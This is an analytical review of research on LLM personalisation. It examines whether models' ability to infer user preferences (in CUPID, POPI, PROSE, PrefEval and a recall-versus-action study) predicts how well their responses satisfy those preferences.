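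General capability doesn't produce a high correlation between every pair of tests. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge, although few models had scores on both. He also found that a single component explained 92% of the variance in four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among later reasoning models, of which there were just four. In Zhu's data, several factors predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark slightly better than an overall average did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. CUPID's correlation could therefore have been much lower, so it is evidence against the idea that inference and generation are entirely separate skills.

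A more generally capable model might also write better responses because it infers more of the user's preferences, or capability might improve each skill independently. Both accounts predict a high correlation across models and a lower one among models of equal capability. A low partial correlation therefore doesn't refute the claim that better inference makes a model better at satisfying preferences.

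### One judge for both scores

GPT-4o grades both tasks using the same checklist. Its errors could raise or lower the correlation, depending on which errors the two scores share.

Random errors in the scores lower the observed correlation. It equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of a score's variation that isn't error. For example, if both reliabilities were 0.8, a true correlation of 0.90 would appear as 0.72. This effect is small in CUPID because each model's score is an average over 756 cases, which divides the typical random error by √756, or about 27. If single marks were typically off by two points, the average would be off by about 0.07, while the models' generation scores span almost three points.

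Averaging does not remove an error that always goes in the same direction. Suppose GPT-4o tends to score one model's style of writing too high. That model's scores are then inflated in all 756 cases, and the average contains the full error. If this happens on both tasks, the model moves up on both axes of the scatter plot and the correlation will usually rise.

A systematic error can also lower the correlation. A model that tends to add detail may lose precision on the inference task but score higher on the generation task because it covers more of the checklist. Its inference score would then be too low as a measure of its understanding, and its generation score would be too high.

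If a badly written checklist includes a criterion that is impossible to satisfy, all ten models lose points on that case in both tasks. The ranking of the models hardly changes, so the model-level correlation hardly changes. But within each model, that case would look like a failed inference followed by an unsatisfying response, which would exaggerate the item-level association.

We don't know how large these errors are in CUPID. Kim and colleagues compared the grading with human ratings only for the matching of preferences to checklist items. For the marks from 1 to 10, they relied on a prompt adapted from earlier work in which checklists had made judges more consistent with human preferences. PrefMatcher-7B isn't an independent check, because it was trained on GPT-4o's gradings and could reproduce their errors. GPT-4o is also one of the ten models tested, and it comes sixth on both tasks.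 This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that GPT-4o doesn't overrate its own responses much.

Using a different judge for each task would help, but perhaps less than expected. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models made such similar errors that together they gave only about as much information as two independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

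### What the averages hide

The risk of the ecological fallacy would remain even with hundreds of models and a perfect judge. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the classic demonstration. Across American states, the share of residents born abroad had a correlation of −0.53 with illiteracy, but among individuals the correlation was 0.12. Immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate, but they tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

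To see how much a model's averages leave open, take an invented model that infers 60 of 100 preferences correctly and satisfies 60 of 100. Here are three ways in which that could happen:

| | Same cases | Unrelated | As different as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred and satisfied | 60 | 36 | 20 |
| Inferred but not satisfied | 0 | 24 | 40 |
| Not inferred but satisfied | 0 | 24 | 40 |
| Neither | 40 | 16 | 0 |
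| Use rate, u | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Unaided satisfaction rate, g | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In the first column, the model satisfies only the preferences it has inferred. In the last, it satisfies the preferences it inferred incorrectly more often than those it inferred correctly. All three columns put the model at the same point on a scatter plot of average scores, so no pattern among such points can show which case holds.

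Chen and colleagues found a difference of this kind. Models that solved more problems were better judges on average, but when a model's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, the stronger models were more likely to choose their own. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of these cases in mathematics. Someone who saw only the averages would expect it to be a reliable judge and would not know how unreliable it was on the problems it had failed to solve.

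Two analyses use scores on individual cases instead of each model's average. One measures, for each case, whether the models that inferred the preference best also wrote the best responses, then averages that correlation over all the cases. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* calls this sample-level correlation. It removes differences in difficulty between cases, but general capability can still affect the result because the comparison is between models. The other, the item-level association, removes differences in capability but leaves differences in difficulty. An analyst with all the individual scores could remove both by subtracting the model's average and the case's average from each score before correlating what remains.

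CUPID's published averages allow a cruder check, because they are broken down by type of case. From Consistent to Changing cases, the two models that did best overall became worse at inference and better at generation:

| | Consistent | Changing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, inference F1 | 51.9 | 47.4 | −4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, generation score | 7.50 | 8.21 | +0.71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inference F1 | 58.6 | 54.5 | −4.1 |
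| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generation score | 7.13 | 7.84 | +0.71 |

Inference and generation are related here. The other eight models improved on both tasks, and all gained more in generation than these two did. Across the ten models, the change in inference and the change in generation correlate at 0.83. But a straight line fitted to the changes predicts that a model with no change in inference would still gain about 1.1 points in generation. Something about the Changing cases seems to raise generation scores in a way that the inference scores don't capture.

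The preferences in Changing cases may be easier to satisfy, for example because the user's newer preference is closer to what the model would have written anyway. Or the relevant sessions may come later in the history and influence the draft more directly, whether or not the model can state the preference. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

Kim and colleagues also tried having each model summarise the earlier sessions and then do both tasks from its summaries. The correlation between inference and generation scores was 0.66 in this version. The changes from the original version are more revealing:

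| Change when using summaries | Inference F1 | Generation score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +13.2 | +0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +6.8 | +0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.5 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | −2.8 | +0.88 |

With summaries, Mistral had by far the largest gain in inference but only a small one in generation, while Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote better responses even though its inference score fell slightly. Across all ten models, the two changes have a correlation of −0.15, so knowing how much a model improved on one task is almost no help in predicting how much it improved on the other. This comparison does not isolate the effect of better inference, because summaries change the material for both tasks and may make preferences easier to apply as well as easier to infer. But a developer who used CUPID's inference task to decide whether to add summaries would have expected the most benefit for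 Mistral, whose responses barely improved.

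## What happens when only the inference is changed

To test whether better inference causes better responses, an experimenter has to keep the writing model the same and change only the information it has about the user. In the formula s = g + k(u − g), the aim is to change k while holding u and g fixed. This is difficult because changing that information usually also changes how much text the model has to process, or how plainly that text states the preference.

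### Where CUPID's models lose their points

CUPID's two easier versions come close to changing only the inference. The ten models' average generation score was 6.27 with the full history, 7.73 when Kim and colleagues kept only the relevant sessions, and 9.14 when they supplied the true preference. These averages, and the other comparisons across CUPID's models below, are calculated from the published tables.

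The two steps divide the distance between 6.27 and a perfect 10 into three parts. Models lose 1.46 points because they have to find the right sessions, 1.41 because they have to extract the preference from those sessions, and 0.86 because they don't fully follow a preference even when the prompt states it:

| Points lost in generation | Finding | Extracting | Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 1.46 | 1.41 | 0.86 |
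| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.27 | 1.36 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.04 | 1.85 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.27 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.36 | 1.24 | 2.64 |

On average, finding and extracting account for 77% of the lost points. This is the strongest evidence in CUPID that inference underpins personalisation, and it is much better than the correlation because it compares each model with itself. Mistral 7B is an exception, since half of its losses remain even with the true preference in the prompt. Perfect inference would only raise its score to 7.36.

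The split also helps to explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth in inference but only eighth in generation. When the irrelevant sessions are removed, it gains more than any other model and rises to fourth in generation. Apparently it was fairly good at picking out the relevant sessions when asked about the preference, but not when drafting a response.

The column labels slightly oversimplify what each change affects, though. Removing the irrelevant sessions removes distractions from drafting as well as from inference. When the preference is stated, the model no longer has to infer it or decide whether to apply it, so some of the 1.41 points may come from better use of the preference. One way to check, which CUPID does not include, would be to paste the model's own inferred preference into the prompt before it writes. If the score rose, the model must have been able to infer the preference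 without making full use of it.

The version with only the relevant sessions also gives a rough check on how much generation improves when inference does. In a straight-line fit to the ten models' ordinary scores, generation rises by 0.89 for every 10 points of inference F1. Removing the irrelevant sessions raised F1 by 23.4 points on average, which predicts a generation gain of 2.08, but the actual gain was 1.46. The comparison between models therefore seems to overstate the benefit of better inference, possibly because more capable models do better at both tasks. The maximum generation score of 10 may also have limited the gains.

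Better inference helped all ten models generate better responses, but a model's gain in inference only weakly predicted its gain in generation, with a correlation of 0.29. Given only the relevant sessions, o3-mini has an inference F1 of 57.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 71.0, yet their generation scores are nearly the same, at 8.10 and 8.05.

### When a higher inference score buys little

Kim and colleagues' session summaries also changed the models' input, but with summaries the F1 and generation scores moved together less closely. Mistral shows this most clearly, gaining 13.2 points in F1 but only 0.26 in generation. With the relevant sessions alone, it had gained 23.9 points in F1 and 1.36 in generation. At that ratio, the summaries would have raised its generation score by about 0.75 points.

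The likely reason is that irrelevant preferences remained in the prompt. Summaries raised Mistral's recall from 30.7 to 49.8 but its precision only from 26.9 to 36.0. Kim and colleagues conclude that summaries help a model extract preferences from all the sessions but not focus on the right ones. A model drafting from summaries therefore has clear notes about what the user wants, but most of them apply to other situations. For the chemistry teacher, the note about his advanced class is now as easy to read as the note about his regular one.

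Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved in the opposite direction. Claude's F1 score fell by 2.5 points while its generation score rose by 0.41. Perhaps a short summary is easier to act on than a long conversation, even for a model that can't state the preference any better after reading it. If so, the summaries raised u and left k roughly unchanged.

The results with summaries refute the assumption that any change that raises inference scores will raise satisfaction to match. However, the lack of a positive correlation between changes in inference and generation scores does not refute the claim that better inference causes better responses. Averaged over the ten models, both scores rose slightly, by 2.7 points of F1 for inference and 0.32 for generation.

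### Training the inference step on its own

*POPI* allows a cleaner test because it uses separate models for summarising and writing. The summariser receives a few pairs of responses, each with the user's choice marked. The writing model receives the new request and the summary, but not the pairs. The first stage of training updates only the summariser and leaves the writing model frozen.

The summariser learns from how its summary changes the writer's probabilities. Suppose the user preferred one response to a request and rejected another. For any response y, define

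A(y) = log( P(y | request, summary) / P₀(y | request) )

where P is the probability that the writer gives to y after reading the summary, and P₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model that doesn't see it. The loss is then

loss = −log σ( β × [A(preferred) − A(rejected)] )

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss changes. A summary gets a low loss if it makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For a user who likes explanations a child could follow, "use simple definitions" does this, but "explain things well" probably doesn't, because it raises the likelihood of both responses about equally.

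*POPI* includes a derivation that breaks the average loss into three terms:

loss = writer's error + constant − information in the summary

The writer's error is how far the writer's predictions are from the user's true pattern of choices, given the summary. The last term is the mutual information between the summary and the user's choice, which is how much the summary reduces uncertainty about that choice once the request is known. A summary is not rewarded for repeating the request, so the training discourages what Kim and colleagues call shallow inference.

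The tests use three datasets: ELIX, scientific explanations for five levels of education; Review, reviews that vary in sentiment and length; and Roleplay, open conversation for users with detailed invented personas. GPT-4o receives the user's true persona and chooses between a personalised response and one the same writer produced without any information about the user. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the personalised response won, so 50 means no benefit.

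| What the writer receives | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, raw pairs | 49.3 | 53.5 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained summary | 47.4 | 57.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained summary | 63.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 |
| Eight other writers, raw pairs | 63.1 | 62.9 | 43.0 |
| Eight other writers, untrained summary | 55.8 | 54.3 | 47.6 |
| Eight other writers, trained summary | 70.8 | 79.9 | 52.6 |

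The first three rows use the same writer, so the differences come from the text it reads. Trained summaries are also far shorter than untrained ones, at about 53 tokens on ELIX compared with 536, and brevity alone might have helped. To check this, the researchers told the untrained summariser to be brief. Its summaries shrank to about 79 tokens but won 47.5% of comparisons on ELIX, almost the same share as the long ones, so the content of the trained summaries made the difference.

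The first half of the table is somewhat circular, because the training rewarded summaries for helping that particular writer. The second half is more convincing, because none of the eight other writers, which include Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, took part in the training, and the same summaries still helped on ELIX and Review. On ELIX, summaries from the trained 3B model did better (70.8%) than summaries from a 90B model without this training (64.0%).

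The benefit isn't uniform. DeepSeek-R1 won 79.4% of comparisons on ELIX with the raw pairs and 70.9% with the trained summary. The margins of error overlap, but a strong reasoning model may do better with the raw pairs than with a summary of them. On Roleplay, three of the eight writers did worse with the trained summaries than with the untrained ones. The researchers think Roleplay's eight pairs per user cover too many topics to reveal much about the persona. All of these results come from a single training run, so we don't know how much they would vary if the training were repeated.

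In another experiment, the researchers trained a 1B summariser and a 1B writer in alternation, so that each could adapt to the other. The summaries grew to about 2,000 tokens. With the writer trained alongside the summariser, they won 54.6% of comparisons, but with the original writer they won only 17.0%. Summaries from the usual two-stage training won 52.5% with the original writer. Apparently, a summary can contain information that one model can use but that makes another model's output worse, so its value depends partly on the model using it.

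No part of POPI's training compares a summary with the user's true preference. The examples from ELIX do look accurate. The summary for a user with a child's persona calls for simple definitions, and the one for an expert calls for technical jargon. But POPI shows only that more useful summaries lead to better responses, and testing whether more accurate ones do would require a score for accuracy.

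### Equally accurate, unequally useful

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, measured both accuracy and usefulness. Their method, PROSE, infers how a user likes emails and article summaries written. It drafts a text using its current description of those preferences, compares the draft with what the user wrote, and revises the description, for up to five rounds. It then breaks the description into components and drops any that the user's other texts don't support.

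*PREDICT* (2024) had already described the same three steps of refining, splitting and checking. It splits preferences because a compound one may be wrong in only one part, and a system that judged it whole would throw out the correct parts too.

In PROSE's benchmark, PLUME, GPT-4o simulates users who each have a fixed set of preferences. An LLM judge rates how similar the inferred description is to the true one, from 0 to 4. It also rates how well the finished text shows each true preference, from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to 2 (clearly exhibits it). The scores below are averages over both tasks and four language models. The last column, calculated from the other scores, shows how far each method moves the writing score from its level when the model is given no preferences towards its level when given the true ones.

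| What the writer receives | Similarity of description (0 to 4) | Writing score (−2 to 2) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0% |
| Description from CIPHER-5 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 39% |
| Description from PROSE | 1.49 | 1.07 | 73% |
| True preference | 3.87 | 1.83 | 100% |

CIPHER-5 is a version of an earlier method that infers the preference in a single step. Its descriptions are about as accurate as PROSE's according to the judge, but they close only about half as much of the gap. On emails alone, CIPHER-5's descriptions are more accurate than PROSE's (1.69 against 1.47), but its writing is much worse (0.25 against 1.24).

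One possible explanation is that CIPHER-5's descriptions are much shorter. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, they are around 56 characters long, while PROSE's are around 450 to 530. A judge might consider a short phrase moderately similar to the true preference even though it gives the writer little information. The prompts also matter. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran a single-step equivalent of CIPHER with PROSE's prompts, it scored 1.34 for similarity, lower than CIPHER-5, and 0.74 for writing. About two thirds of PROSE's writing advantage over CIPHER-5 was therefore present before any refinement.

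Across six variants of PROSE, the similarity and writing scores correlate at 0.72. Adding the two versions of CIPHER that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested lowers the correlation to 0.01. Both figures are calculated from published averages and cover very few methods, eight at most, but they suggest that an accuracy score is a reasonable guide when comparing small changes to one system and a poor guide when the systems word their descriptions differently.

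A cleaner test varied only how complete the preference was. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave a writing agent every possible subset of a user's true preferences. This avoids most differences in wording, because every subset draws on the same correct parts. On PLUME, similarity and writing scores correlated at 0.73. This is close to CUPID's 0.764 but means something different, because here the experimenters set the accuracy themselves.

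But the effect depends on what the users want. On PRELUDE, an older benchmark with the same tasks but different preferences, the correlation was 0.42. For emails alone, it was 0.18 on PRELUDE and 0.79 on PLUME. Many of PRELUDE's preferences overlap or describe things that a language model does anyway, such as writing clearly. Telling the writer the true preference improved the writing score by 0.62 points on PRELUDE's emails, compared with 2.91 on PLUME's. In the formula's terms, g was already high on PRELUDE's emails, so better inference could add little.

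The best writing in PLUME came from methods that gave the models examples of the user's past texts. With examples alone, the models scored 1.37, well above PROSE's 1.07. With both examples and a description of the user's preferences, they scored 1.49, although these descriptions were slightly less accurate than PROSE's usual ones. Some of what matters to a user, such as the format of a forum post, seems to be easier to convey through examples than in a description.

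### Predicting a choice and writing a response

Many personalised systems learn to predict which of two responses a user would choose, and store what they learn in a vector or in the model's weights, without ever stating the user's preferences. For these systems, accuracy means predicting choices correctly, and the question is whether better predictions lead to better responses.

*POPI* reports both the win rate and accuracy, meaning how often personalisation shifted the writer's probabilities towards the response the user had preferred. Across nine methods on three datasets, the two measures correlated at 0.80, but these 27 points mix datasets of different difficulty. Within each dataset, the correlation was 0.93 on Review, 0.81 on ELIX and 0.34 on Roleplay.

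Three of the methods, LoRe, PAL-A and PAL-B, learn a vector for each user and train the writer to use it. On Roleplay, they predict users' choices with almost identical accuracy, between 66.6% and 66.9%, but their win rates against unpersonalised responses, as judged by GPT-4o, are 65.3%, 28.4% and 33.0%. PAL-A and PAL-B predict choices better than chance, yet their responses usually lose to unpersonalised ones. These results show that a system can learn to rank two finished responses without learning to produce a good one, but they don't isolate the effect of inference, because the training also changed the writer.

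In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared their system, AlignXplore+, which writes a summary of the user, with six other summarisers. The same model, Qwen3-8B, read every summary and performed the final task, which makes the comparison cleaner in that respect. AlignXplore+'s training reward is the probability that another model gives to the user's actual choice after reading the summary.

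On AlignX, where the reader has to pick the response that the user preferred, AlignXplore+ led with 75.0% and DeepSeek-R1's summaries reached 65.9%. On HiCUPID, where the reader has to write a response, DeepSeek-R1's summaries were slightly better, at 63.9 against 62.4 for AlignXplore+. The original AlignXplore came second on AlignX and last on HiCUPID. Across all seven summarisers, the two scores correlate at 0.04 (calculated from the published table), so a summariser's AlignX score would have been almost no help in predicting how it would do on HiCUPID. The low correlation isn't surprising, because the two benchmarks have different users and different kinds of history, and AlignXplore+ was trained on data from AlignX.

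Qwen3-8B did much better at the writing with a summary from any of the seven summarisers than with the full history, which gave a score of 47.0 on HiCUPID. On a test of film recommendations, the full history did better, with 88.6% against 82.8% for the best summary. A list of films may contain many small clues that a summary leaves out, whereas much of the text in a long conversation has nothing to do with the user's preferences.

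The model that reads the summaries matters here, as it did in *POPI*. With Qwen2.5-7B as the reader, AlignXplore+'s summaries beat DeepSeek-R1's on AlignX by 9.8 percentage points. With GPT-OSS-20B, the lead shrank to 1.3 points. AlignXplore+ stays ahead of systems of similar size with both readers, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the quality of its summaries is intrinsic. That seems right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the reader.

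In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) compared inferred and accurate descriptions of 50 famous people. They asked a small model, Zephyr-7B, to infer each person's background and preferences from examples of responses that GPT-4, playing that person, liked. GPT-4 also wrote a reference description of each person after being told their name. Zephyr's descriptions captured little that was specific to each person. Their word overlap with the reference description was 0.23, compared with 0.22 for the description of somebody chosen at random.

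Tang and colleagues then gave Zephyr different descriptions of a person and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the response that person would prefer. Zephyr's own inferences helped slightly and the reference descriptions helped most, as one would expect if accuracy matters. But the effects were small and appeared on questions that divide people, such as those about politics. Performance fell on questions about a person's own interests. The reference descriptions also helped more than the person's name did, even though Zephyr's training data probably included text about many of these people. Tang and colleagues conclude that a person's preferences need to be stated explicitly in the prompt, even when the model may already have information about that person from training.

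## When a model knows a preference but does not act on it

Feng and colleagues tested each of 1,000 preferences both with a question about it and with a task in which it should matter. The results show how often a system recalls a preference but does not use it.

### Two tests of the same preference

The preferences belong to 50 invented users, with 20 tested for each. A user's history contains about 80 short conversations, roughly 30,000 tokens in all, and each tested preference appears in only one of them. Every history has three versions, which differ only in how the user reveals the 20 preferences. For a user with hay fever, they look like this:

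- In the explicit version, the user tells the assistant about sneezing and itchy eyes every spring.
- In the incidental version, the user wants help polishing an email that happens to mention frequent sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park.
- In the inferential version, the user describes watery eyes on windy days with blossoms and asks for tablets that don't cause drowsiness, but never mentions an allergy.

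The recall test is a direct question, such as whether the user has any seasonal allergies. GPT-5 compares the answer with the correct one and marks it pass or fail. Every model that Feng and colleagues checked passed fewer than 3% of these tests without the history, so models rarely pass by guessing.

The behaviour test is an ordinary request, such as a location and packing list for a spring picnic. It runs in a separate session so that the direct question can't influence the response. GPT-5 compares the response with one that the tested model wrote without the history. The response passes if it accounts for the preference in a way the other doesn't. Passing is slightly different from satisfying the preference. If both responses suggest an indoor picnic, the user gets a suitable answer but the model fails the test.

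GPT-5 also had information about which response came from the system with access to the history, which could have biased its verdicts. When Feng and colleagues hid this information in 200 cases, GPT-5 gave the same verdict in 95% of them, and the changed verdicts were split equally between the two directions.

Four of the 16 systems tested are language models that read the whole history in the prompt: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The other twelve are memory systems, which store or search the history and pass selected parts of it to a writing model, always GPT-4o-mini.

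### How often recall leads to action

The table counts the four possible outcomes for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had the highest use rate. These counts, and the correlations and group averages given later for this experiment, were calculated from the published tables.

| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, 1,000 preferences | Explicit | Incidental | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled and acted on | 816 | 249 | 501 |
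| Recalled but not acted on | 177 | 241 | 303 |
| Not recalled but acted on | 6 | 178 | 94 |
| Neither | 1 | 332 | 102 |
| Use rate, u | 82% | 51% | 62% |

Feng and colleagues state that even the best systems act on no more than about two thirds of the preferences they recall, based on Claude's average use rate of 65%. Claude's rate varied widely around that average, and it acted on 82% of the recalled preferences that users had stated outright.

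When preferences are explicit, models mostly fail by not acting on them rather than by not recalling them. The 16 systems recalled 92% of explicit preferences on average but acted on only 43%. Eight systems recalled more than 97% but acted on between 35% and 82%, so recall scores are almost useless for predicting how these eight behave.

Recall is a much bigger problem when users don't state their preferences. Average recall was 22% for incidental preferences and 38% for inferential ones. The incidental version requires less reasoning but is harder, probably because the clue is a side detail in a conversation about something else. In the inferential version, the whole conversation is about the relevant topic.

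Feng and colleagues' conclusion that unstated preferences expose failures of storage holds for the weaker systems, but less so for the strongest. Claude failed to act on 405 inferential preferences, 303 of which it had recalled. As models get better at inference, failures to use recalled preferences should make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

A memory system can greatly raise the use rate without changing the writing model. GPT-4o-mini had an average use rate of 16.3% when it read the full history, but 54.6% with Mem0, which extracts short facts from each conversation and retrieves those that seem relevant to the request. With explicit preferences, Mem0 raised recall from 84% to 98% and action from 20% to 71%. Better recall can't explain most of the gain in action, because recall was already high.

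Feng and colleagues suggest that Mem0 presents information in a form the model can act on more easily. The comparison with HippoRAG-v2, which retrieves from a knowledge graph, fits this explanation. HippoRAG-v2 also recalled 98% of the explicit preferences, but GPT-4o-mini acted on only 35% of them.

The twelve memory systems used preferences about health and emotional life least often, at average rates of 18% and 25%, compared with 30% to 34% for the other types. Failing to use these preferences could also do the most harm, for example if a system recommends a dish with peanuts to someone who is allergic to them. The rates may be lower because these preferences are less directly linked to the request. Recommending a restaurant to someone who likes a certain cuisine is easier than recognising that pollen matters for a picnic.

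However, all twelve systems use the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, for writing. Feng and colleagues write that health preferences have the lowest use rates across all systems, but their tables show the opposite for Claude, whose average use rates for health and emotional preferences were both 71%, higher than for any other type. The weakness may therefore be mainly in GPT-4o-mini.

### A high correlation and a small gap

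Averaged over the three versions, recall and action correlate at 0.91 across the 16 systems. The correlation is 0.89 both among the four models that read the whole history and among the twelve memory systems. Four models are too few to establish much. The result for the memory systems is more informative because they all use the same writing model, so differences in writing ability can't explain it. But finding the right conversation helps a memory system on both tests, so the correlation doesn't show that being able to state a preference leads the model to act on it.

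All these correlations are higher than CUPID's 0.764, and these published results, unlike CUPID's, also allow a comparison within each system. The next table compares the use rate with the unaided rate, g, for inferential preferences. Explicit preferences are less suitable because the better systems recalled nearly all of them, leaving too few failures for comparison.

| Inferential preferences | Acted on when recalled, u | Acted on when not recalled, g | Difference |
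|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 18% | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 23% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 52% | 45% | 7 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 62% | 48% | 14 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 46% | 33% | 13 |

GPT-4o-mini was no more likely to act on a preference it could recall than on one it couldn't. The same was true of explicit preferences, where the rates were 20% and 19%. Claude was more likely to act on the preferences it recalled, but only by 14 percentage points.

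Across the 16 systems, recall of inferential preferences and action on them correlate at 0.89. Within each system, the correlation between passing one test and passing the other is between −0.01 and 0.19. Some of this difference is expected, because a single pass or fail is a much noisier measurement than an average over 1,000 of them. Mistakes by the judge would also shrink the gap between u and g. Even so, a developer who saw only the correlation of 0.89 would probably greatly overestimate how much recall affected behaviour.

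The formula from the first section, s = k·u + (1 − k)·g, shows how both results can be true. Claude acted on 59.5% of the inferential preferences and GPT-4o-mini on 17.6%. Suppose Claude had recalled only 11.3% of them, as GPT-4o-mini did, but kept its own values of u and g. It would then have acted on

0.113 × 62.3% + 0.887 × 48.0% ≈ 49.6%

With worse recall, Claude would have lost about 10 points of its 42-point advantage. The other 32 points come from Claude acting more often on both recalled and unrecalled preferences. This calculation assumes that u and g would stay the same if recall fell, which may not be exactly true, but it suggests that better recall is a fairly small part of Claude's advantage.

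Oddly, Claude acted on 48% of the preferences it couldn't state. It may have inferred part of a preference, enough to influence a draft but not to answer the question correctly. Other conversations with the same user could also have brought the response closer to what the user wanted.

### Where Mem0 lost the preference

Feng and colleagues took all 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the recall test but failed the behaviour test, and repeated the behaviour test with the conversation containing the preference directly in the prompt. If the response now passed, they attributed the original failure to retrieval, since the system had apparently not found the conversation the first time. If it still failed, they put the preference itself into the prompt, for example "This user has a pollen allergy". They attributed the failure to comprehension if the response then passed, and to application if it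 did not.

| Cause of the failure | All 722 cases | Explicit (273) | Incidental (168) | Inferential (281) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 30.7% | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% |
| Comprehension | 53.0% | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% |
| Application | 16.2% | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% |

GPT-4o-mini rarely failed to apply a preference that the prompt stated outright. The 117 application failures are 6% of the 1,809 preferences that Mem0 recalled. This agrees with CUPID, where most models wrote good responses when given the true preference.

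But 84% of the failures came before application, when Mem0 failed to retrieve or understand the preference. This is puzzling because Mem0 had correctly answered a direct question about every one of these preferences.

Mem0 can store a preference and still fail to retrieve it. It searches its notes for material related to the current request. A question about seasonal allergies retrieves the note about hay fever because they share a subject. A request for a picnic location may instead retrieve notes about parks and food, and miss the one about hay fever.

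The direct question also makes comprehension easier. The question in one recall test is whether the user appreciates quiet mornings with tea, and the correct answer is yes. The model only has to check this suggestion against the conversation. In the matching behaviour test, the request is for a small gift that would make the user's mornings nicer, and the model has to come up with tea without a hint.

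The word "comprehension" may also be misleading. Among the explicit preferences, 95 failures were classed as comprehension failures, even though the prompt included a conversation in which the user had made the preference the main point. GPT-4o-mini probably understood a user who said "I'm really into kaiseki" (a type of Japanese multi-course meal) but didn't connect the remark to the new request. Replacing the conversation with a one-line preference means the model no longer has to extract it, but also strongly hints that the preference matters. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so some of the comprehension failures could just as well count as failures of use.

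The percentages are also somewhat uncertain because each change to the prompt lets the model retry a test it has already failed. Some of the new passes will be due to chance, which would make application failures look rarer than they are.

### Does knowing when asked count as inference?

The explicit version measures only memory, because the user has already stated the preference. The inferential version requires the model to reason from clues, but the question specifies what to reason about.

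CUPID's inference task requires more because the model receives a new request and must infer which preference applies, without a question that points to the right topic. To pass, it must find the relevant conversation and connect it with the request, the two steps at which Mem0 usually failed. Many cases that Feng and colleagues count as "recalled but not acted on" would therefore count as failed inference in CUPID.

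This makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. A low use rate after a direct question doesn't show that models ignore preferences they have inferred in CUPID's stricter sense. If Feng and colleagues had used CUPID's inference task, they would probably have found fewer correct inferences and a higher use rate. But their results show that a model can have a preference available, and confirm it when asked, without using it in a task. A product team that checks its assistant's memory by asking "what do you know about me?" would miss this failure.

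### One sentence of reminder

An earlier experiment with PrefEval shows how much a model's answers depend on whether it uses the preference information it already has. Zhao and colleagues added one sentence after the user's question, asking the model to consider the earlier discussion and answer in line with the user's preference. The sentence didn't say what the preference was. The table shows the share of acceptable responses to questions about restaurants while travelling, with the preference stated by the user at the start of the conversation.

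| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 10 turns, with reminder | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 300 turns | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 300 turns, with reminder | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.98 |

After ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro could find the preference and follow it nearly every time when reminded, but usually failed to follow it without a reminder. After 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder didn't help at all, probably because the model could no longer find the preference. Only o1-preview, a reasoning model, still benefited fully from the reminder at that length.

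These figures cover one topic, but the pattern at ten turns is similar across all 20 topics. Claude 3 Sonnet's average rose from 13% to 99% with the reminder. Llama 3 70B's rose less, from 12% to 46%.

The multiple-choice version of PrefEval shows a similar gap. In conversations of about 3,000 tokens and without a reminder, the six main models picked the right option 42% to 74% of the time, but wrote an acceptable response only 10% to 17% of the time. The options contain part of the answer, but they also prompt the model to consider what the user would like.

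CUPID's writing prompt includes a mild reminder to consider what the user may prefer. This should raise the use rate, so that failed inference accounts for a larger share of the remaining failures. Without the reminder, CUPID might have found lower generation scores and weaker evidence that inference is the main obstacle. Users don't normally end their requests by asking the assistant to remember their preferences, although a developer could put such an instruction in the system prompt.

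Reminders changed both the number and the kinds of errors that models made. Zhao and colleagues sort failed responses into four types. In a preference-unaware violation, the response contradicts the preference and never mentions it. In a hallucination violation, it refers to a preference the user doesn't have and breaks the real one. In an inconsistency violation, it acknowledges the right preference but breaks it anyway. An unhelpful response breaks no preference but gives no useful answer.

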